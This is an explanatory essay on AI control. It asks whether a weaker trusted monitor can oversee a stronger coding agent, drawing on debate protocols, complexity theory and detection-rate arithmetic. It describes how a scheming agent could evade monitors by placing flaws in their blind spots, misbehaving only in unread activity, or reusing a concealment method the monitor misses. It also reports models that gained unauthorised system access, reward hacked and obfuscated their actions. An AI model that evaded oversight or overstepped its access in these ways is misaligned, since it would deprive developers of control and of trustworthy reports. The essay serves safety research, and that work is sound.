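# Can a weaker trusted AI keep watch over a stronger one? The structural advantages of the overseer and their limits

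## The claim, its five parts and the terms needed to assess it

Trusted monitoring is a way to supervise an AI model that may be acting against its developer's wishes. As the survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes it, a strong model does the work, a weaker model scores how suspicious each piece looks, and people audit the pieces with the highest scores. The weaker model is the overseer because the developer has more reason to trust it, since a model that struggles to keep up a deception over many steps is unlikely to be carrying one out. But the same weakness may keep it from understanding the work it reads.

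The argument that a weaker trusted AI can still keep watch over a stronger one comes from AI control researchers, who since 2023 have studied how to get useful work safely out of a model while assuming the worst about it. Their work is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines this problem as whether an overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning.

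### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a software company lets a strong coding agent make 5,000 changes a day to its code. The agent is the *untrusted model*. The *trusted monitor* is a weaker model that the company judges unlikely to deceive, and it reads and scores each change. The *capability gap* is how far the agent exceeds the monitor in general ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested how much this gap matters by giving agents a side task in addition to their assigned one and asking another model to detect it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the relative strength of agent and monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected the side task.

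*Generation* means writing a change, and *verification* means judging whether a given change is correct or harmless. A change can pass one of these judgements and fail the other, since faulty code may do no damage and code that passes every test may contain a back door.

Suppose five of the day's 5,000 changes are harmful, so the *base rate* is 0.1%. If the monitor flags four of the five, its *detection rate* is 80%. If it also flags one in a hundred harmless changes, its *false-alarm rate* is 1%, or about 50 changes. The reviewers then receive about 54 flagged changes, of which four are harmful. If they have time to review 50 a day, their *audit budget* is 50, and about four flagged changes go unreviewed.

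Besides submitting changes, an agent runs commands, installs packages and exchanges messages with other agents. *Coverage* is the share of all this activity that any monitor reads, so a monitor that sees only finished changes can have an excellent detection rate and poor coverage. *Resampling* means asking the agent for a new version of a step before anything takes effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the *chain of thought*. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can read, especially the chain of thought. *Correlated misses* are failures of detection that share a cause. For example, a monitor that overlooks a flaw because it does not know some quirk of a programming language will probably overlook the same flaw again.

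### The five premises

The case for the weaker overseer rests on five claims:

1. Verification is easier than generation, so the monitor can judge work it could not have produced.
2. The monitor sees what the untrusted model does, and often the reasoning behind it.
3. The developer can have a suspicious step drawn again before it takes effect.
4. Misconduct has to escape notice many times, while the monitor needs to catch it only once.
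5. People audit what the monitor flags, so its score does not have to settle the matter.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an early form of the claim about verification in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he stated as a general principle that "evaluation is easier than generation." For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. Their agreement does not show that they are right, however, and committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* adds the example of sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check.

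For the coding agent, Leike's exceptions matter more than his examples. He warned that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. He also left open whether checking code is easier than writing it when the checker isn't allowed to run it. Nobody can safely run a change that might break out of its test environment, and Leike allowed that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. So the premise holds only if the harm is visible in what the monitor can safely inspect, and if checking stays easy even when the author of the work is trying to make it hard. The theory of computation has exact results on when checking is easier, though mostly for problems much tidier than a code base.

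The overseer's advantage in seeing what the untrusted model does depends on a complete record that the model cannot alter. If the monitor reads the chain of thought, that text must also reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Developers can undermine this condition by using the monitor as a training signal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, cautions against doing so because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

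Redrawing a step helps only before the step is carried out. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which the developer draws several candidates from the same model and carries out the least suspicious one. If every candidate looks suspicious, that is a reason to audit. The method assumes that the model does not misbehave in every draw and that the monitor can rank the candidates correctly even when it would not flag any of them.

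Whether misconduct must escape notice many times depends on the harm. An agent that wants to degrade a code base slowly needs hundreds of successes, whereas an agent that leaks a password needs one. The premise also requires that misses be at least partly independent and that a catch have consequences. Independence matters because a blind spot that hides the first attempt will also hide the hundredth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that, for AI checkers in general, verification figures can look stable while the real quality of the work falls if checker and doer share failure modes. Models trained on similar data by similar methods are obvious candidates for this problem.

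The human audit requires that reviewers can tell true flags from false ones and that the flags fit the budget. Reviewers can judge a flag more easily when the monitor gives reasons rather than a bare score. Leike (2023) observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is much easier to confirm when someone names the faulty line and the input that triggers it than to find unaided. The budget is the harder constraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* contrasts agents' work, which grows with computing power, with oversight, which grows only as fast as people can supply it. If the company's agent went from 5,000 changes a day to 50,000 at the same rates, the monitor would send about 540 flags to reviewers who can read 50.

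### Coverage, detection and response

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Monitoring is meant to reduce opportunity. METR concluded that the agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

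How much opportunity a monitor removes depends on a product. To stop a harmful act, some monitor must read it, must flag it, and the flag must lead to a response before the damage is done:

*protection = coverage × detection rate × response in time*

The detection rate counts only acts that a monitor reads, and response in time counts only acts that it flags, so the factors multiply. With coverage of 0.9, a detection rate of 0.8 and a timely response in 0.9 of flagged cases, the developer stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 65% of harmful acts. If coverage falls to 0.1, the developer stops only 7%. Even a monitor that detected every harmful act it read would raise that only to 9%, because most activity would still go unread.

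The calculation favors the developer by treating coverage of harmful acts as equal to coverage of all activity. If the untrusted model can tell which of its activity the monitors don't read, and acts badly only there, the monitors may read 90% of all activity and still cover close to none of the harmful acts.

Response in time depends on the kind of harm. The company can revert a bad code change the next morning, but it cannot undo a data leak. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Such a review can teach a company a lot about its models,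 but it comes too late to stop an irreversible act, so the last factor is zero however good the monitor is.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and concealment

A figure such as "80% detection" means little unless we know what the monitor was looking for. If an agent breaks a payment page because nobody told it that some customers use an old browser, it has made an honest mistake. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that the system did not know its outputs would cause, and misalignment as harm it knowingly causes against the developer's intent. They use "know" broadly, to cover any reason for the harm that lies in the model or its training rather than in the outside world. Misalignment in this sense includes both shortcuts and deliberate concealment, which pose very different problems for a monitor.

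A shortcut is meant to complete the task or raise its score, while concealment is meant to hide something from the overseer. The standard example of a shortcut is reward hacking, in which a model fools its training process and collects the reward without doing the work. Anthropic's preliminary finding in the evaluation incidents was recklessness of this general type. The models were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a security exercise, and they used motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real. In a separate risk report, Anthropic distinguished shortcuts from concealment, noting a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions of the model, active obfuscation.

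One can gradually become the other. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent rewarded in training for how many of its changes the company deploys. It learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with wider permissions and less oversight, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. In 2025 they had not yet seen a model develop a long-term goal like this one through a flaw in how it generalises from its training.

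How well a monitor catches accidental mistakes does not show how well it will catch flaws that an agent hides on purpose. Suppose that in tests a monitor catches 95 of 100 accidental bugs, and that the five it misses all involve the timing of two processes. Future accidental bugs will occur in roughly the same proportions, so 95% is a fair forecast for them. But an agent that chooses where to put a flaw, and has some idea of what the monitor misses, will put it among the timing faults, where the detection rate is zero. Shortcuts fall somewhere between, because the agent isn't trying to evade the monitor, but training that rewarded shortcuts only when nobody noticed them will have favoured ones that are hard to notice.

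Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, proposes judging every oversight method twice. The first assessment assumes that no model is scheming (working against its developers while appearing cooperative) and compares results with correct answers that the experimenters have held back. The second assumes that the strongest model schemes in whatever way damages the method most. A good result in the first is weak evidence of a good result in the second, because a scheming model might recognise the easily checked test cases and behave well on them.

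### The sceptic's position: every fixed monitor is outgrown

The sceptic can accept all five premises for today's models but deny that they will hold for future ones. If the untrusted model improves while the monitor stays the same, at some capability gap the stronger model can write changes whose harm depends on something the monitor cannot understand. From then on, the monitor's scores carry no information about those changes. Shah and colleagues, who favour monitoring, agree that supervising a more capable system gets harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed.

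*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states the objection more precisely. A good verifier would be sound, need little compute, and withstand a generator that training has pushed to exploit it. The paper finds all three properties together only in formally grounded domains such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. In other domains, fixed judges fail under enough pressure. When developers train a model against a learned judge, the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls. This is good evidence about judges used as training targets, but it applies only partly to a monitor whose scores never feed back into training, because such a monitor faces much less of that pressure.

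*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, makes the even stronger claim that a strictly weaker overseer always has a blind spot that can completely hide some harmful self-modification, and that adding more overseers only moves the problem. Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that an undetectable violation exists, not how often a real model would find one. Its standard is also certification once and for all, whereas a developer who uses monitors is trying to lower the probability of a violation.

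Developers can replace the monitor as models improve, so only the gap in capability between the monitor and the model it watches matters. This works as long as developers can establish that the newer monitors are trustworthy, which presumably gets harder as they become more capable. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) makes a larger concession, that a reviewer will be unable to judge every change. It proposes, explicitly as opinion, that people judge the decisions and contracts against which automated tools then check the changes, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes themselves.

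The objection is serious because most of the five advantages depend on the monitor's score. If the monitor cannot recognise a kind of harm, no step of that kind looks suspicious enough to redraw, repeated attempts all pass, and the auditors spend their day on false alarms. Audits of randomly chosen changes do not depend on the score, but in the coding example 50 of them a day would find a harmful change only about once every 20 days. Whether a weaker monitor can keep watch therefore depends heavily on how fast the detection rate falls as the capability gap grows, and on whether the ability to check work must keep pace with the ability to produce it. In some formal settings it need not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points to results in complexity theory showing that a weak verifier can judge claims about computations it could not perform itself.

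## What computational theory says about checking work one could not produce

### Finding a tour and checking one

On a map of 20 towns where roads connect only some pairs, a *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by confirming that every town appears once and that a road leads from each town to the next. This takes about 20 look-ups for 20 towns and about 1,000 for 1,000 towns. Finding a trip is far harder. Twenty towns have about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible circular orders, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. For 30 towns, it would need more than a hundred trillion years. Much faster methods exist, but in the worst case the running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

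Complexity theorists sort problems by this kind of growth. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle is in NP because the trip itself can serve as the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, there is no fast general method of finding Hamiltonian cycles, because such a method would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

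This is the best case for a weaker overseer. Whether a trip is valid doesn't depend on the skill or motives of whoever proposed it, and the checker need not understand how the proposer found it. A small neural network can learn to check trips without learning to find them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model that told valid trips from invalid ones with 99% accuracy on new maps but never produced a valid one.

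### "Does the task" and "does nothing else"

Proving that a map has no Hamiltonian cycle is sometimes simple, since a town with only one road rules out any round trip. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every map without a cycle, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A proof has to account somehow for all 6 × 10¹⁶ orders. A single valid trip would refute the claim "this map has no cycle", and problems like this, whose "no" answers have short certificates, form the class *coNP*.

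"This program does nothing harmful" has the same form, because it is a claim about every input the program might receive. A single input that makes the program leak a password disproves the claim, but proving it by testing would require trying every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

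Checking that a program does its task is usually easier than checking that it never does anything harmful. Both are claims about every input, but users mostly supply ordinary inputs, so a sample of ordinary inputs is good evidence that the program does its task. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Visitors can check the features they use this way, but they could click through the site all day without discovering that it forwards one person's messages to a stranger on one date next year.

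To show that a change is harmful, a monitor has to find an input or a chain of events that causes damage. This is a search, so the monitor has the harder job of finding an answer rather than checking one. If its flag names the damage, the people who audit the flag still have the easier job of checking. The theory therefore supports their audit much better than it supports the monitor's decision to leave a change unflagged.

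Generating an answer can also be easier than checking one simply because many different answers are correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare this to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may still be hard to trace. If one in fifty possible answers is correct, someone who draws answers at random and checks each one will need fifty tries on average. Their example is producing two networks with different structures. Anyone can do it by giving one network an extra link. But given two large networks with equally many links, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always determines whether they are the same network with the labels shuffled. Checking can still be easy when there are many right answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and the last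 digit is enough to tell whether a number is one of them.

The company's coding agent is like the dart thrower. Thousands of different changes would repair the payment page, and an honest programmer can choose one that is plainly harmless. The monitor has to judge whatever the agent submits, including changes close to the line between harmless and harmful, which an agent with bad intentions has good reason to submit.

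### Rice's theorem and how to avoid it

Rice's theorem sets a more general limit. It applies to any property that concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

To prove this for harm, suppose a perfect detector could tell whether any program is harmful. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in a sealed environment, discards its output and, if the first finishes, deletes the customer database. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes, so the detector could be used to tell whether any program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

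The theorem applies equally to weak and strong monitors, so it supports scepticism about weak ones less than one might expect. Even a monitor far more capable than the untrusted model could not decide every case. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle, though only by checking an infeasible number of states.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to a judge who must answer correctly about every program, whereas an overseer may reject any program it cannot clear. Suppose the company accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls. Every such program finishes, and a checker can enforce the rule by reading the code. The company will reject many programs that would also have finished, but it will never accept one that runs forever.

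Type systems apply the same idea to more useful programs. A programming language can require every function that opens a network connection to declare this in its type. A checker then compares declarations instead of predicting behaviour, and if the type system is sound, no undeclared connection gets through. Machine-checked proofs go further. The agent submits its code with a formal proof that the code has some property, and a small proof checker such as Lean, which mathematicians use, checks the proof line by line. This doesn't require a very capable model, even though writing the proof may.

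Keeping changes small is less reliable. Replacing one character can alter what a program does on every input, so the theorem still applies to short changes. Keeping changes small helps when the company also limits what they can affect. For example, a reviewer who knows that a change can affect only the wording of a help page has little left to rule out.

Under all these restrictions, the overseer rejects some harmless work, and somebody has to define harm in advance. A property like "opens no undeclared network connection" is easy to write in a formal language, but "does nothing the company would regret" is not. Even a flawless proof gives no protection if it proves the wrong property. For ordinary software, writing a full specification can take as much work as writing the code.

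### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker that can ask questions, and choose them at random, is much more powerful than one that can only read a certificate. Suppose a powerful but untrusted *prover* claims that the two networks have different structures. The *verifier* secretly flips a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a strong enough prover can always tell, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both equally well and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers make the verifier almost certain that the structures differ. This is a claim about every possible relabelling, which the verifier could not have settled itself and for which nobody knows a short certificate.

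Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. This holds however long the problem takes to solve. The result, known as IP = PSPACE, covers all of NP and coNP. Even the claim that a map has no Hamiltonian cycle therefore has an interactive proof, which a lying prover will almost certainly fail.

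The honest prover may have to carry out a computation of exponential length to answer the verifier's questions. Later work on delegating computation to untrusted servers produced *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the prover does a polynomial amount of work and the verifier does far less work than repeating the computation would take.

The theorems need a task with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once the computation can consult a *black box*, a source of answers that the parties can query but cannot look inside. Shamir's method rewrites the whole computation as algebra and tests the algebra at random points, which is impossible for a source whose workings are hidden. Human judgement is such a black box, so the classical guarantee no longer applies if any step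 of the computation depends on the question "would the company's engineers object to this?" *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly efficient proofs with a single prover to computations that consult a black box. This setting is closer to that of a monitor facing one untrusted model, but most work on black boxes relies on a second prover.

### Two provers that compete

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a much weaker judge decides who won. They showed that with best play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. The result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

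Repeated halving shows how such a debate can work. Debater A claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and states what the computer's memory held at the midpoint. If the claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and B chooses which half to dispute. A then states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge has to check only that step to settle the dispute. But B must know at each stage which half contains the error, so an honest B has to be able to run the computation, which no real model can do when the computation is exponentially long.

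Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. Suppose that careful people could check a piece of work in *T* steps, some of which require human judgement. In the simplest version of their *doubly efficient debate*, debater A writes out all *T* steps, debater B names one as mistaken, and the judge looks only at that step. The judge can also question a separate copy of either debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. The paper proves that an honest debater then always wins with effort of roughly *T* × log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* becomes. If a model drafts a long contract, for example, the human reads only the disputed clause.

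This version unrealistically treats human judgement as fixed. When people's answers vary, the number of judgements needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly a small shift in their answers can change the final result. The saving disappears unless *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A debater who leaves out a study must predict what share of human raters would find it flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, raters vote on that study alone, and the debater loses if the prediction was too far off. An honest debater wins such a debate with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

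The theorems assume that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question that might arise, and that the human judges correctly, at least on average. It is still unknown what happens when people are wrong about some set of questions. The theorems also assume that the honest debater can write out an argument that people could check from start to finish if they had the time. A model that recognises a safe change from long experience, much as a doctor recognises an illness at a glance, may be right but unable to give such an argument.

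In trusted monitoring, the weaker model has to find the flaw itself, but in a debate it could act as the judge, and a second strong model would have to find the flaw. Debate's guarantee holds when at least one debater plays honestly to win, so it does not cover two copies of an untrusted model that cooperate against the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out the whole argument gives up the appeal of the 2018 proposal, which let debaters zoom in on the disputed point without spelling out the rest. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described why zooming in fails. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer so that both sides knew it contained an error but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

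*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose that *x* is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known efficient method can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. At least one of the claims about the intervals is false, but to win, the honest debater must identify which one, and that would require factoring *x*. Whichever interval it picks, the dishonest debater can divide that interval into smaller ones and make the same claim about each.

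In this example, a judge could trust the quick test. Most disputes have no such test, and then the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone inspects looks fine. One side insists there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument. A monitor has the same problem when a change to 200 files seems wrong as a whole but no single file looks suspicious. If it flags every such change, it will flag a lot of honest work.

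### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol lets an honest critic win without finding the error in the opponent's argument. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The critic, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question simple enough for a human to answer. Alice is rewarded only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and her reward is proportional to the size of that error.

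Suppose Alice makes twelve assertions, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 1/12 chance of being false. Any assertion Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/12. If she hides the error again at the next level, he is off by about 1/144. Alice gains almost nothing because she can't locate the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each debater. An honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

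*1 / ρ^(d+1)*

against any Bob, however powerful, where *d* is the number of levels in the debate and *ρ* measures how fragile her argument is. For any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her expected payoff to

*(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η*

where *η* is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. So lying costs Alice money, so to speak, and training that rewards the payoffs should push her towards correct answers.

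The honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that she puts forward, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, her conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. Suppose that eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are flawed, so *ρ* is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all twelve subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it, and *ρ* rises to 12.

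This matters for monitoring because "this change is harmless" is naturally a fragile argument. Every part must be harmless, so one back door makes the claim false. The paper estimates that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as *ρ^d*. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates for the argument from a majority of studies and about 3 million for the argument that needs every part, which is no better than examining all the parts. A programmer can sometimes make the argument sturdier, and the paper suggests overlapping tests so that the argument doesn't depend on any single one. But an attacker who needs only one untested path may still get past them.

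When Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. This protects the judge from false claims, since Bob's guarantee does not depend on stability. The 2025 result therefore solves only part of the problem that Barnes and Christiano found. It stops a liar from benefiting from obfuscation, but some honest debaters still have no way to prove a complicated truth.

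The theorem also leaves open how to obtain a good Bob. The proof shows that one exists and that he needs only a limited number of queries to Alice's abilities. But the procedure that constructs him consults the true answers at every step, and finding these takes an exponential amount of computation, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is good enough. The limit on his effort also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With twelve subclaims, the factor is about 69 billion. Bob may need less effort than this upper bound allows, but the guarantee is useful only when each claim splits into a handful of parts.

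Another weakness is that the result holds on average over a range of questions. With 5 harmful changes among 5,000, a model that called every change harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. An average guarantee has to be much tighter than 99.9% before the company can learn anything from it about the 5 harmful changes.

The theory is also new and may still contain mistakes. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which was caused by the definition of stability. It also suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step can invalidate the result, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

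### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise that checking is easier than producing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People draw this premise from the conjecture that P and NP differ, he argues, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that finishes. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it finishes.

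His general claim is right, and the cases above support it. Checking is easier than solving when the problem is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, but not when it is to show that two networks have different structures, and checking for harmlessness is more like the second problem. A commenter defended the usual view formally, arguing that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking cannot be harder than solving because the checker could ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. That is correct, but it doesn't help a weak monitor, which by assumption cannot do what the strong model does.

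The best reply in the discussion was that an overseer who asks for a program that finishes can reject an impenetrable one and ask for one that obviously finishes, which an honest programmer can easily provide. This is also how an overseer can get around Rice's theorem, and it works against Wentworth's example. Defenders of the post answered that a clever adversary will look for programs that seem obviously fine but are not. The reply to that was that someone could then point out the trick, and a claim about a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm. One commenter had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking but malicious code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise most of the tricks once somebody had explained them.

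I find that evidence weaker than it looks — the contest entries are the ones whose tricks people know about.

A trick that nobody has spotted cannot appear among the examples, as the defenders of the post also observed, so the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence that they are rare. The reply also depends on somebody being able to find the flaw and point it out, which is the opponent's job in a debate but the monitor's in trusted monitoring.

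The two sides also disagreed about how much an overseer has to catch. The defenders argued that peer review seems easier than writing a paper only because reviewers need not catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The critic replied that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching misconduct. Such a chance may well be enough to protect against slow sabotage, but not against the leak of a single password.

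Wentworth's objection therefore refutes the slogan, but it does not rule out every use of a weaker overseer. A company can still accept only work submitted in a form its monitor can check. But each time the monitor rejects a change it cannot understand, the company either loses a harmless piece of work or has to ask a person to review it, and people can review only so many changes a day.

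## The mathematics of repeated attempts, false alarms and limited audits

### How small chances add up

A monitor that misses most misconduct can still be useful if the untrusted model has to misbehave many times. Let *p* be the chance that the monitor detects any one attempt, so that it misses the attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely, the monitor misses all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

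*1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the company's coding agent needs 20 small changes to weaken the login system. The monitor misses all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so it detects at least one with probability 88%. The probability of detection is 41% for five changes and 99.5% for 50.

The same formula shows how false alarms accumulate when the agent is honest. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes, an honest agent has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in 20 changes and a 63% chance in 100. A flag on a single change is ten times as likely if the change is harmful than if it is harmless. Over 20 changes, however, an agent that misbehaves in all of them is only about five times as likely as an honest one to be flagged at least once.

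Waiting for a second flag restores most of the evidence's strength. The misbehaving agent gets two or more flags in 61% of cases and the honest one in 1.7%, so the ratio rises to about 36. This again assumes that flags are independent, but false flags cluster too. An honest agent that spends the day rewriting password code may trigger a flag with every change.

### Misses that share a cause

The 10% in the example is an average over many kinds of misconduct, and an agent may stick to one kind. In the extreme case, the monitor averages 10% because it always detects one kind in ten and never detects the other nine. If the agent then picks a kind at random and keeps to it, the chance of detection is 10% whether it makes one attempt or a thousand.

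A less extreme case lets *p* vary smoothly between kinds. Statisticians often describe such variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve Beta(0.1, 0.9) has the same mean of 0.1 but is very uneven. The monitor detects about 62% of kinds less than once in a hundred attempts, and about 8% of kinds more than half the time. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*n* over this curve gives the probability that the monitor misses every attempt:

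*(0.9 / 1) × (1.9 / 2) × (2.9 / 3) × … × ((n − 0.1) / n)*

For 20 attempts the product is 0.69, so the chance of at least one detection is about 31% instead of 88%.

Each factor in the product is the chance of missing the next attempt when the monitor has missed all the earlier ones. The monitor has a 10% chance of detecting the first attempt, 5% for the second if it missed the first, and 0.5% for the twentieth if it missed the first nineteen. The chance falls because every miss is evidence that the agent is using a kind of misconduct the monitor doesn't recognise. If attempts are independent, seven are enough for an even chance of detecting at least one. With the Beta curve, an even chance takes about 530 attempts, and an 88% chance takes about 700 million.

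The Beta curve is only an illustration, and a developer would have to estimate the real spread by testing the monitor on many separate kinds of misconduct. But whatever the shape of the real spread, any variation in *p* between kinds lowers the chance, for a given average, of catching at least one of several attempts of the same kind.

If the agent instead chose a new kind of misconduct at random for each attempt, the figure would return to 88%. Repeated attempts help the overseer more reliably against shortcuts than against concealment. An agent that takes whatever shortcut the current task offers may vary its misconduct without meaning to, but one with something to hide can keep using a method that has worked or that it knows the monitor misses.

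*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives an example of such blindness. In the plainest cases of its test, the only giveaway was a value of the wrong type for its field. A 20-line program can make this check perfectly, but nine language models averaged 60.9%, not far above chance, and the best reached 70%. Adding a sentence to the instructions that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Scores showed no clear link to the models' general capability, so switching to a stronger monitor would not have been a dependable remedy.

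### Adding more monitors

The formula also applies to several monitors reading the same change. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, only 4% of harmful changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning, recommends several layers of monitoring that "hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes".

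Research on language models' errors gives some reason to doubt this hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. The errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially stronger for accurate models and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the paper's preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

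These results slightly favour a weak monitor. When an agent writes a bug because it misunderstands something, a monitor with the same misunderstanding will approve the bug. A weaker model from another developer should share fewer such misunderstandings with the agent than a strong model from the agent's own developer would. But the weaker model also makes more mistakes of its own, so the net benefit is uncertain. Both papers studied models that were answering test questions and had no reason to mislead anyone, so their findings bear mainly on honest mistakes.

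### When one success is enough

Repetition helps the overseer only with attempts that come before the damage. A single password leak does the damage, so *n* is 1, and a monitor with *p* = 0.1 has a 10% chance of detecting it. A 90% chance would require a monitor with *p* = 0.9.

Many harms fall between a leak and slow sabotage. Suppose every undetected act does some damage, the attempts are independent, and the developer stops the agent at the first detection. If the monitor has a probability *p* = 0.1 of detecting each attempt, an agent that would otherwise continue indefinitely succeeds nine times on average before it is caught. The company may tolerate nine untidy functions, but nine stolen customer records would be more serious.

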